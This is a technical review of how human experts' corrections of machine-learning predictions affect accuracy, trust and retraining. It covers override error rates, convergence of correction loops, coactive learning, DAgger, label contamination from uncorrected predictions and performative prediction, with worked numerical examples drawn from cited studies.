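*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, reports that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and may accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. The review presents this as a case against overriding AI more often, which the experiments so far might suggest experts should do. Some critics conclude that if an AI is consistently better than people at a task, a human reviewer only adds noise. The first block of the heart-sound trial fits this argument.

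As the first section explained, review helps only while experts fix more answers than they spoil. At the detection and false-alarm rates from EduPanel, an expert reviewing 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, would flag 44 of the errors and 90 of the right answers, so about two out of three flags would be mistaken. If the expert replaced every flagged answer and corrected all 44 errors, accuracy would still fall from 90% to 85.4%. At these rates, replacing every flagged answer helps only if the model is less than about 81% accurate. This is a worst case, because an expert who doubts an answer can look again and keep it.

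In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, corrections did slightly more harm than good on difficult cases. In one of its two experiments, 359 people recruited online looked at blurred photographs, each with a box meant to enclose a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In 60% of the photographs the box was exactly right. In the rest it covered a quarter of the face or missed it completely. On average, the initial boxes covered 65% of the face.

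After participants corrected the boxes, coverage rose to 88% on photographs where faces were easy to find but fell slightly, to 62%, on the hard ones. People fixed many of the wrong boxes on hard photographs, but they also moved boxes that had been exactly right, which cancelled out the benefit. The participants were not experts and had only six seconds, less time than a radiologist has. Still, a reviewer who can't tell what is in an image may do better to mask the prediction than to replace it.

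A correction log from everyday work shows how often staff change predictions, but not how often those changes are right. An override rate of 5% could reflect excellent review, needless interference or a mixture of both. Telling these apart requires later test results or a blind audit that covers both the predictions staff changed and the ones they left alone. Even then, some apparent mistakes will be cases on which experts disagree.

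Neely recommends testing this more directly by planting known errors among the cases and measuring how often reviewers catch them. EduPanel's experience suggests planting errors of several sizes, since one overall rate doesn't show the large differences between them. Staff would have to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on the outputs or used them to train a model.

Such a test should measure each reviewer separately. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 4,000 people took a face-recognition test. Their ability varied widely, and the highest scorers agreed most with facial-recognition algorithms. The study measured agreement, not whether people caught errors. But its lead author, David Dobolyi, argues that organisations need to measure how good a person is at the task, just as they do for an AI model.

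### Does the power to correct raise trust?

Being able to correct a model might make experts more willing to use it, or remind them how often it fails. Two experiments seem to have produced opposite results.

Miyake, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting Doctor's Reliance on AI Through Labeling for Training Data*, asked 25 radiologists and radiographers to outline the diaphragm on 40 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, participants chose whether to use an AI or draw the lines alone. Depending on the condition, those who chose the AI could label its output as correct or incorrect, modify it, do both, or do neither. Participants chose the AI more often when they could label or modify its output. The reported statistics imply that the option to modify raised use by about 32 percentage points. When participants could already label the output, letting them modify it as well made little further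 difference.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 crowd workers review 90 photographs in three rounds. A supposed AI had drawn boxes around the faces. All the workers judged whether each result was right, but only some could delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. In all three cases, the workers who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than those who only judged the results.

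| | Miyake and colleagues | Honeycutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Radiologists and radiographers | Crowd workers |
| Share of outputs that were right | 90% | 80% |
| Alternative to correcting | Handing the case over without seeing the output | Judging the output without fixing it |
| What the researchers measured | How often people chose the AI | Estimated accuracy and agreement with statements about trust |
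| Effect of correcting | More use | Less trust |

Both results can be true, since a doctor may prefer a tool whose output they can check, yet think less of it after fixing its mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting an error takes more effort than confirming a right answer, so people remember the errors better. Their participants noticed when the system improved. Those who corrected it and saw it improve were more confident that it was using their feedback than those who saw no change, but they didn't trust it more than people who had only watched did.

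The design of Miyake and colleagues' study makes its result harder to interpret. In the condition without labelling or modifying, participants who chose the AI never saw what it had drawn. They may have chosen it more often in the other conditions because they could see the output, whether or not they could change it. That condition also always came first, so familiarity with the task could explain part of the rise. A radiologist with more than 20 years of experience drew the 40 "AI" outlines and deliberately made four of them wrong. Using the AI more often also does not necessarily improve accuracy, because people who do so will accept more errors unless they catch them.

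The order in which people see a model's errors could also affect how they correct it later. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* tested this with the blurred faces by placing most of the wrong boxes early in the session, placing them late or spreading them evenly. Seeing the errors early made people slightly less likely to follow wrong boxes on hard photographs. Their final box positions overlapped the wrong boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ between the groups.

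The other experiment had 354 participants and two sessions. In the first session, the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the photographs, depending on the group. The researchers then announced an update and gave everyone the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were right. In that session, the groups agreed with the model to almost the same extent and trusted it equally. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they know a model has changed. However, the participants had corrected only 40 photographs before the update, and a radiologist who has worked with the same model for months may find it harder to reset theirs.

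## Does repeated correction converge, and on what?

A team may say a model has converged when it stops changing, when the expert stops correcting it, or when its error against an independent reference standard stops falling. These can happen at different times.

Suppose the true value of a measurement is 0, the model's first estimate is 10 and the expert believes the value is −2. Each round of correction moves the model halfway to the expert's view, so after *n* rounds its estimate is −2 + 12 × (½)ⁿ.

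| Round | Model's estimate | Gap to the expert's view | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| After many rounds | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The model passes close to the truth as it moves toward the expert's view of −2, so its error falls to 0.5 and then rises toward 2. Its gap to that view halves every round. A correction log records only this gap, so the model would appear to improve throughout. An expert who can't see gaps smaller than 1 would stop correcting after round 4, with the model at −1.25. The model is most accurate after round 3, but only someone with a reference standard could know that.

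The final error of 2 is still much lower than the initial 10. If the model had started with an error of 1, the same corrections would have doubled it.

A model can also stop changing while the expert still finds errors. RootPainter3D kept its current model until a better one appeared, so the physician could keep correcting the same version for some time. When the film restorer had nothing left to correct, this showed only that they were satisfied with the colours.

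### Where does the loop settle?

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, studied a firm that trains each new model on the decisions people made with the previous model's help. The new model is better or worse than the previous one depending on whether people's changes made the answers more or less accurate. The loop reaches a stable point when those changes make no net difference to accuracy. There may be several stable points, some much less accurate than others. A firm that measures only how well the model matches people's decisions can't tell which one it has reached.

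Sühr and colleagues assume that each new model exactly reproduces the quality of the previous round's decisions. Under that assumption, the first section's formula for delivered accuracy shows where the loop settles. If the expert fixes a share *d* of the errors and spoils a share *s* of the right answers, accuracy stops changing when fixes and spoiled answers balance:

(1 − *a*)*d* = *a* × *s*, so *a* = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

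The expert in the first section fixed 60% of errors and spoiled about 1.1% of right answers, which gives a stable point of 98.2%. At EduPanel's rates, the stable point is about 81%, the same as the break-even accuracy from the previous section. With those rates, an expert who replaced every flagged answer would lower a more accurate model's accuracy towards 81% with each round. In practice, a new model may do better than its labels because training can average out scattered label errors. The expert's rates may also change as the model changes.

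To estimate a stable point, Sühr and colleagues gave packing puzzles to 1,408 people recruited online. Each puzzle listed 18 items with weights and values, and participants tried to pack the most value without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best answer exactly. Some participants saw a recommendation from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92% of the best possible value. People who saw the weakest model's recommendations scored 89.4%, and those who saw the strongest model's scored 92.6%. The difference between that score and the strongest model's own could be chance, so the researchers put the stable point at about 92%. People without any recommendation scored 90.9%, so repeated correction would gain little over unaided work.

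Participants sometimes submitted a worse solution than the recommended one, although the screen showed the value of both. Always keeping the better of the two would have raised the stable point. Larger bonuses made no clear difference to people working without recommendations. The researchers trained all six models on perfect solutions, not on participants' answers, and drew lines between the six results, so the 92% is an estimate of where a real loop might settle.

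### A theorem about an imperfect verifier

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved where a loop settles when a verifier, human or machine, accepts or rejects the model's outputs. Their setting is linear regression. Each outcome *y* is a weighted sum of the inputs *x* plus random noise, and the model has to estimate the true weights, θ. The verifier has its own idea of the weights, *c*, which the researchers call its "knowledge center". The process works as follows:

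1. Fit the model to a set of real data.
2. Use the model to generate artificial examples, including random noise.
3. Accept an example if |*y* − *x*·*c*| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *t*, meaning that its outcome is close enough to what the verifier expects. A smaller *r* makes the verifier stricter, and *t* allows for noise.
4. Fit a new model to the accepted examples alone, then return to step 2.

The proof assumes that the true weights lie within a distance *r* of *c*, that the verifier never changes, and that the artificial inputs point along a fixed set of perpendicular directions. The number of accepted examples per direction, *n*ⱼ in round *j*, must never fall. If θₖ is the model's estimate after *k* rounds, then

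average of ‖θₖ − *c*‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × average of ‖θ₀ − *c*‖² + *p*σ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(*k* − *j*) − 1) ÷ *n*ⱼ

Here *p* is the number of weights, σ² is the variance of the noise, ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1. The first term shrinks every round, by 36% if ρ is 0.8. The second term comes from the noise and disappears if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. The model therefore converges on *c*, even if *c* is wrong.

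The filter causes this by rejecting unevenly. Suppose the model's outcomes for some input scatter around 10, while the verifier expects 8 and accepts anything from 5 to 11. The verifier rejects more high outcomes than low ones, so the accepted outcomes average less than 10 and the next model moves towards 8. Once the outcomes centre on 8, the verifier rejects equally on both sides and the model stays there. With a stricter verifier, the model still settles at 8 but gets there faster.

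Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Unbiased verifier.** The knowledge center is the truth, and the model keeps approaching it. This takes repeated rounds even with unlimited examples in each.
- **Mildly biased verifier.** The model improves at first, because filtering removes random error. It then levels off or gets worse as the verifier's bias builds up.
- **Strongly biased verifier.** Retraining makes the model worse than it was at the start.

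With repeated correction, the model's error converges to the distance between the verifier's center and the truth. Correction therefore improves accuracy in the long run only if the verifier's center is closer to the truth than the first model was.

The researchers simulated 60 rounds of training with a biased verifier, and the model converged on the verifier's center, as predicted. They also tested an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network kept the 10% of generated images that looked most real. The best score for distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With a weaker second network, quality levelled off early or declined. In a third test, a small language model wrote news summaries, and a program kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written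 ones. Scores rose over the first few of 15 rounds and then settled. None of the three experiments used a human verifier.

### When the expert corrects instead of filtering

A filter can only choose among the model's own outputs, while a correction supplies the expert's answer. This should pull the model towards the expert's view more strongly. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analysed a loop with corrections. They represent a correction of strength γ as a mixture:

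corrected output = (model's output + γ × best model's output) ÷ (1 + γ)

When the correction strength γ is 0, nothing changes. At γ = 1, half of the mixture comes from the best possible model, and a very large γ replaces the output almost completely. Each round also includes the original real data. If the model starts close enough to the best one and the share of generated data is small enough, stronger correction provably keeps later versions closer to the best one.

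The theorem assumes that corrections always move the model towards the best possible one. An expert's corrections move it towards the expert's own view, so the theorem supports the idea that correction pulls the model strongly, but does not show that it pulls the model towards the truth. In the main experiment, a physics simulator corrected generated human movements, and the model avoided collapse over 50 rounds, even with as many generated examples as real ones.

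Human correction can also stop moving the model sooner than the verifier in Yi and colleagues' proof does. Their filter moves the model all the way to the center, because random noise always puts some examples past the filter's cutoff. An expert who leaves small errors alone stops moving the model before it gets there, as in the opening example, where the model stayed at −1.25.

Anchoring also slows convergence. The Greek teachers in the previous section removed only about half of an error on average. If the expert in the opening example did the same, the gap would shrink by a quarter each round instead of by half. The model would be at 1.8 after four rounds, but it would still end at −2. Adding independently verified labels changes the end point. If a quarter of the labels in every round came from the reference standard, the model would settle at −1.5.

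### Coactive learning: when is a partial correction enough?

An expert may improve an answer without making it perfect. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proved that a model can learn from such corrections if each one is a large enough improvement. They measure progress by regret, which is how much worse the model's answers are than the best available ones. Let *U* be the value of an answer to the user. Then, over *T* rounds,

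average regret = (1 ÷ *T*) Σₜ [*U*(best answer) − *U*(model's answer)]

A correction is "α-informative" if it achieves at least a share α of the possible improvement. Suppose an outline is worth 0.80 and the best one would be worth 1.00. With α = 0.25, the correction must raise it to at least 0.85. If it falls short, the shortfall is the slack, ξ. The program describes each answer by a list of features and scores it with a weighted sum. After each correction, it adds the features of the corrected answer to the weights and subtracts those of its own answer. This guarantees

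average regret ≤ (1 ÷ α*T*) Σₜ ξₜ + 2*R*‖*w*‖ ÷ (α√*T*)

where *R* is the greatest length of a feature list and *w* is the user's true set of weights. The second term falls as corrections accumulate, but halving it takes four times as many. No other method can improve on that rate in general. The first term doesn't fall unless the average slack does.

The effect of missed errors on this guarantee depends on whether the expert misses them at random or always misses the same kind. Suppose an expert has a 44% chance of fully fixing any error, whatever its kind. The average improvement is then 44% of what was possible, so α is 0.44 and there is no slack. Under a version of the theorem for average improvements, expected regret still goes to zero, although the bound is about 2.3 times as large as with perfect corrections. But if the expert always misses the same kind of error, the average improvement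 on those cases is zero, and each one adds its full regret to the bound. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) gives a similar bound for robots that learn from users' improvements to their movements.

A correction that makes an answer worse adds more to the sum. If it lowers the answer's value by 0.05 and α is 0.25, it adds 0.20 on top of the error it left in place. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked how often feedback helps, using data from 16 students' Google searches. Moving the results the students had clicked to the top of the list improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and made it worse for about 10%. The students were not deliberately correcting anything, so an expert's rates could be quite different.

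The theorem also assumes that the model has access to all the relevant features the expert uses, as *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out. A doctor who corrects a risk score after reading notes that the model never receives will keep producing slack. In a web-ranking test where no weighted sum could fit the relevance ratings, Shivaswamy and Joachims found that regret levelled off above zero.

Even zero regret doesn't mean the answers are accurate, because *U* measures what the user values. In the opening example, an expert who prefers answers near −2 would have no regret at −2, where the true error is 2.

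### DAgger: relabelling the situations that the model reaches

Some predictions affect the model's later inputs. A transcription program that uses its reading of one letter to help predict the next can turn one misreading into several. A program trained only on an expert's own work may never learn to recover from such mistakes, because the expert seldom makes them.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation":

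1. Train a model on the expert's own actions.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat, then keep the version that does best on validation data.

Suppose a task has *H* steps, each costing at most 1, and a model trained only on the expert's work disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert meets. Its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as *H*²ε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 100, so the bound allows the model to fail at every step. For DAgger, the bound is

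model's cost ≤ expert's cost + *uH*ε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the situations collected over all rounds. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. If *u* is 1, the middle term in the example is only 1.

The proof defines regret differently, as the average loss of the models used so far minus the average loss of the best single model in hindsight. A "no-regret" method brings this difference to zero. The guarantee applies to at least one of the models used, not necessarily the last, so a developer should keep the earlier ones.

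Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. The model drove one lap per round, which produced about 1,000 situations for the expert to label. After 15 rounds it no longer fell off the track. A model trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were similar. On handwritten words, training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. DAgger's advantage matters less for tasks such as outlining organs on unrelated scans, where an error on one scan doesn't affect the next.

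Labelling 1,000 situations per round is also tiring. In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) asked the expert only about situations where several versions of the model gave different predictions. In two simulated control tasks, this did about as well as DAgger while asking the expert fewer questions. However, the expert isn't asked about a mistake if all the versions make it.

How the expert is asked for a label also matters. In the original method, the expert supplies an action for each situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as deciding whether they agree with the model's action and, if not, what it should have done. An expert who sees the model's action first may anchor on it. If they approve a wrong action, it enters the training data as a correct one (see the next section). The bound doesn't cover this, because it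 assumes the labels are the expert's own choices and measures ε against them.

### Learning from the expert's reasons

An expert can also explain a correction. In discriminative feature feedback, the program predicts a label and shows an earlier case with that label as its reason. If the prediction is wrong, the expert gives the right label and names a feature that separates the two cases. For example, a program might label a dolphin a fish because it resembles a halibut, and the expert might reply that halibut have gills and dolphins don't.

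The usual analysis assumes that all cases fall into *m* groups, each with one label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proves that even with a perfect teacher, the worst-case number of mistakes must grow in proportion to *m*². It also allows for exceptions, where the teacher makes an error or the case doesn't fit its group.

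Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, later reduced the cost of exceptions. The program keeps a list of rules and adds a condition to a rule each time the expert explains a mistake. A rule built on valid feedback never needs more than *m* − 1 conditions, so the program deletes any rule that reaches *m*. With at most *k* exceptions,

total mistakes ≤ *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk*

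With 10 groups and no exceptions, the program makes at most 90 mistakes, however many cases it processes. Each exception can add at most 10 more mistakes. An error that the expert misses counts as an exception, because the program treats any answer the expert doesn't correct as right. If cases arrive at random and 2% are exceptions, the mistake rate of another of Sabato's algorithms approaches 2%.

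Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups. They describe a task in which a single explanation reveals the whole rule, while a program given only labels could keep making mistakes forever. But explanations can also make learning more fragile. If the best program makes at most *b* mistakes with a perfect teacher, then with *k* exceptions it makes at most (*k* + 1)*b* + *k*. For *b* = 10 and *k* = 5, that is 65 mistakes, and they proved that some tasks can force at least 53.

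So no method can guarantee zero regret for every task of this kind, where regret is the number of mistakes beyond the number of exceptions, averaged over all rounds. The proof uses cases that the teacher has mislabelled. The program keeps citing such a case as the reason for its predictions, and the expert's explanations of how new cases differ from it are useless. The program can't detect this until it has made many mistakes. This result is for a worst case, in which each new case depends on what the program did before. No-regret methods do exist for some tasks.

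### Experts who tire or change their minds

The coactive bound uses one value of α for the whole run. Suppose an expert's corrections achieve half of the possible improvement in the morning but only a tenth by evening. Either α must be lowered from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the bound five times as large, or the evening's shortfall must be counted as slack. A tired expert also makes fewer corrections, which can look like convergence.

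Some learning methods cope with uneven corrections better than others. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) compared several on noisy data, and those that gave most weight to fixing the latest error did relatively poorly. Without a limit on effort, another method made large changes after the first few corrections, which took the most effort, and then adjusted slowly. It did much better when the researchers limited the effort a simulated expert could spend on each case. Short review sessions may therefore do less harm than long ones that end in careless corrections.

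All these guarantees compare the model with a fixed standard, but people's standards can change. In a study by Fiebrink and colleagues, cited by Sporring, people who trained gesture-controlled music systems changed their training strategies, and sometimes their goals, after seeing how their systems behaved. DAgger would train on labels from both before and after such a change, so the model would learn a mixture of the old and new standards. Dasgupta and Sabato suggest that a program can ignore contradictory labels for the same case, but it would then also ignore an expert who had changed their mind for a good reason.

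Inconsistency can prevent convergence without making the model less accurate. If two experts take turns in the opening example, one believing the value is −2 and the other +2, the model ends up alternating between about −0.67 and +0.67. Its error is a third of what it would be if either expert worked alone, but only because their biases point in opposite directions.

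## What happens when uncorrected predictions become training labels?

Many review systems let an expert accept a prediction by doing nothing, then store it in the same form as a label that an expert has checked and confirmed. Label contamination begins at this step. Experts leave errors unchanged for several reasons, as an earlier section explained, but the stored label doesn't show which one applied, and the next model trains on the error as if it were correct.

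Software can avoid using uncorrected predictions as labels by leaving unmarked predictions out of the loss, as RootPainter3D does. A program that trains on whole finished outlines also trains on any errors the expert left in them.

### One false positive through two updates

Suppose a model flags a chest X-ray when it puts the probability of a tumour above 0.50. It gives an X-ray of a harmless scar 0.51, the radiologist misses the error, and the software stores the label "tumour".

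1. **First update.** Training on this label raises the model's probability for the scar from 0.51 to 0.70. Similar images move with it. Another patient's scar, which would have scored 0.46, now scores 0.55, so the model flags it. The radiologist misses this error too.
2. **Second update.** The training set now contains two scars labelled as tumours. The model becomes more confident about both, and a third patient's scar moves from 0.44 to 0.53.

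If the radiologist had relabelled the first scar, the first update would have lowered the scores of similar scars instead. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this cycle error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, and warn that a model can end up predicting its own past outputs rather than the condition it was meant to detect.

### A model of label flipping

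Adam and colleagues simulated the cycle with a simple rule. Let *y* be the true label, which is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 if not. The recorded label is then:

- 1 if *y* = 1;
- 1 with probability *p*, and otherwise 0, if *y* = 0 but the model predicts 1;
- 0 if *y* = 0 and the model predicts 0.

The model flags a share γ of true negatives, which is its false positive rate. A share γ × *p* of true negatives then receive a wrong label, where *p* is the probability that a false positive becomes a wrong label. This probability is below 1 when people reject some false positives, or when acting on one doesn't always change the outcome. In a review system that stores every error the expert leaves in place, *p* is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of errors the expert fixes. At the 44% detection rate in the EduPanel experiment, *p* would be at least 0.56.

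The main analysis assumes the worst case, *p* = 1, where every false positive becomes the recorded label. This is equivalent to letting the model decide alone. The researchers also assume that only false positives flip labels. They give the example of an intensive-care model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. Clinicians move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record seems to confirm the prediction. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found in an earlier simulation that the false positive rate kept growing with each update if clinicians fully trusted the model.

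Even a low false positive rate can make a large share of the positive labels wrong when the outcome is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the model flags 1% of the other 990, it produces about ten false positives. With *p* = 1, about half of the positive labels in the record are wrong.

### What speeds up or slows the decline?

Adam and colleagues ran their main simulations on MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive care records from Boston, with about 31,000 cases. The models predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. The researchers trained them on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated them every year and tested each version on the next year's patients. They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), called AUROC in earlier sections.

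Developers often choose the alert threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of deaths that the model predicts with the share of its alerts that are correct. On these records, that choice gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 9%, led to a higher AUC on average after 2002. With the largest network, the stricter threshold's F1 score started lower but ended higher.

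**Model size.** The researchers compared five models, from logistic regression to a network with four hidden layers. Size made no clear difference when the initial false positive rate was 10%. At 20%, the largest network's performance declined much faster than logistic regression's, although when no labels were flipped, the network did better once enough data had accumulated. A large network has enough capacity to fit the wrong labels. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two standard ways to limit overfitting, slowed the decline substantially.

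Frequent updates did more harm than infrequent ones when the researchers discarded older cases, because cases with flipped labels soon made up a larger share of the training set. When the researchers kept all past data, the frequency of updates made no significant difference.

One comparison tested whether it is better to correct errors or to prevent them with a stricter threshold. The first model had a false positive rate of 20%, and each false positive had a probability *p* = 0.5 of becoming a label. The second model had a stricter threshold and a false positive rate of 10%, but all of its false positives became labels (*p* = 1). Both began by putting wrong labels on 10% of the true negatives, but the model with random corrections kept a considerably higher AUC.

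The researchers explain that a stricter threshold removes only the errors near the cut-off, so all of the model's most confident errors enter the training data. Random correction fixes some errors of every kind, so the next training set also includes correct labels for similar cases. This is encouraging for expert review, but experts don't miss errors at random. If a radiologist overlooks every scar of a certain shape, *p* is 1 for those scars, whatever its average across all errors.

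### Why can a worsening model look stable?

As the first section showed, testing a model against labels that contain its own errors makes it look more accurate than it is. Repeated updates can also hide a decline. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the model always finds 80 of them. After several updates, its false positive rate has risen from 10% to 20%, and *p* is 1.

| | Before the updates | After the updates |
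|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 180 |
| True accuracy | 89% | 80% |
| Accuracy against recorded labels | 98% | 98% |
| True share of ill patients found | 80% | 80% |
| Share found, against recorded labels | 89% | 93% |

The recorded labels show no false positives, because each one changed the patient's label to ill. The only visible errors are the 20 ill patients the model missed. The model seems to find more of the ill patients as it gets worse, because the record now lists many healthy patients as ill.

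Review that catches some of the errors reduces this distortion. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy that imperfect human checking would report. In the notation of the first section, where *a* is true model accuracy, *d* the share of errors that the expert changes and *s* the share of right answers that the expert changes,

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

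This gives the 93% in the first section's example. A developer who knows *d* and *s* can work backwards:

*a* = (measured accuracy − 1 + *d*) ÷ (*d* − *s*)

The correction log can't supply either number, so the developer needs a blind audit or later test results.

### How far can a bias grow?

New human labels can limit the damage. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a dataset that grows each round by *m* cases that people label and *k* cases that the current model labels. They tracked a bias, meaning the average of some property of the predictions, such as the share of photographs labelled "nurse". If training never moves this average by more than δ from its value in the training data, then in every later round

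growth in bias ≤ (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m* × δ

If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 20 points with 100 human labels and 900 model labels per round, and 4 points with an even split. The limit doesn't rise with the number of rounds, but without new human labels there is no limit.

The formula follows if the loop has settled, so that the model's bias *B* stays the same from one round of training to the next. A share *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*) of the data has that bias, the human labels have none, and training adds δ. Then *B* = *B* × *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*) + δ, which gives *B* = (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m* × δ.

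Taori and Hashimoto call δ the error in "consistent calibration", which is different from the calibration of probabilities. Suppose a set of photographs shows health workers who could be either nurses or doctors, and two-thirds are nurses. A model that gives each photograph a 67% probability of "nurse" has well-calibrated probabilities. But if the software always outputs the more likely label, it labels everyone a nurse, and δ is 33 percentage points. Choosing labels at random in the original proportions would remove this bias but lower accuracy from 67% to 56%.

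The bound has several assumptions:

- New cases always come from the same population.
- People label a random sample of them, by the same standard as at the start.
- δ holds for any set of labels on these cases and does not increase as the dataset grows.
- Each round uses a newly drawn dataset. This simplifies the proof, but a real dataset would keep its old cases.

Expert review easily breaks the assumption of random sampling, because experts relabel the cases where they notice a problem. A case that an expert reviews and leaves unchanged still has the model's label, so it shouldn't automatically count towards *m*. A hospital whose radiologists open every scan may therefore have far fewer independent labels than scans.

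In experiments, how much the bias grew depended heavily on δ. In Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment, half the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points despite this growth in bias, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

The next test used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. The bound was uninformative here because it exceeded 100% even when only half the labels came from the model.

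In a third test, on text written by a language model, one bias exceeded the calculated limit. The average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when the software searched for the most probable text. This method has no guarantee of consistent calibration, and the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too low.

### When predictions change the outcome

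In the cases so far, the true label has mostly stayed the same while the recorded label changed. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The usual response is to retrain on the new outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation:

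θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from *D*(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's weights in round *t*, and *D*(θₜ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

In a version of the paper's coin-flip example, a group of borrowers defaults 70% of the time when the bank predicts 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the real rate by 0.2 points.

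| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual rate when the bank uses it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 74% |
| After one update | 74% | 74.8% |
| After two updates | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

The stable model's prediction is correct, but a prediction of about 83% would have the lowest squared error. That prediction would be too high, since it would push the actual default rate to about 77%, but with more borrowers defaulting, outcomes would vary less and be easier to predict. Neither model is good for the borrowers, who would default less often if the bank predicted a lower risk.

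Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ε < γ ÷ β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ (which has a new meaning here) measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the loss's slope can change. In the bank example, each update shrinks the gap to the stable point to a fifth of its size. If each extra point in the prediction added more than a point to the real rate, each update would move the predictions further from the stable point.

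Under their conditions, stable models are also close to the ones with the lowest error, but this closeness doesn't guarantee low error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest possible error. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the assumption about how the data respond, and proves convergence for some models without the usual requirement on the loss's curvature. Records can also be incomplete. For example, a lender sees repayments only from people who received loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining can fail to stabilise when a threshold determines which outcomes are visible.

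### Outcomes that a correct alert prevented

A clinical alert is supposed to change the outcome. If a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the record shows a high-risk patient who did well. The label is accurate, so an expert has nothing to correct, but it describes the outcome with treatment, while the model has to be trained to predict the risk without treatment.

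| | Uncorrected false positive | Prevented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Wrong | Right |
| Recorded label | Positive | Negative |
| Likely effect on the next model | Overestimates risk | Underestimates risk |
| Current model, judged by recorded labels | Looks better than it is | Looks worse than it is |

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes both effects on estimated risk. The effects could partly cancel out in a hospital's average figures even though the predictions for individual patients are still wrong. Adam and colleagues excluded prevented outcomes from their definition of error amplification because the two problems need different remedies.

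In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the prevention of predicted outcomes, using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They split the records into ten periods. In each period, they ran the model, changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, and retrained the model on the changed records. The "effective intervention rate" was the share of correctly predicted outcomes that the simulation treated as prevented.

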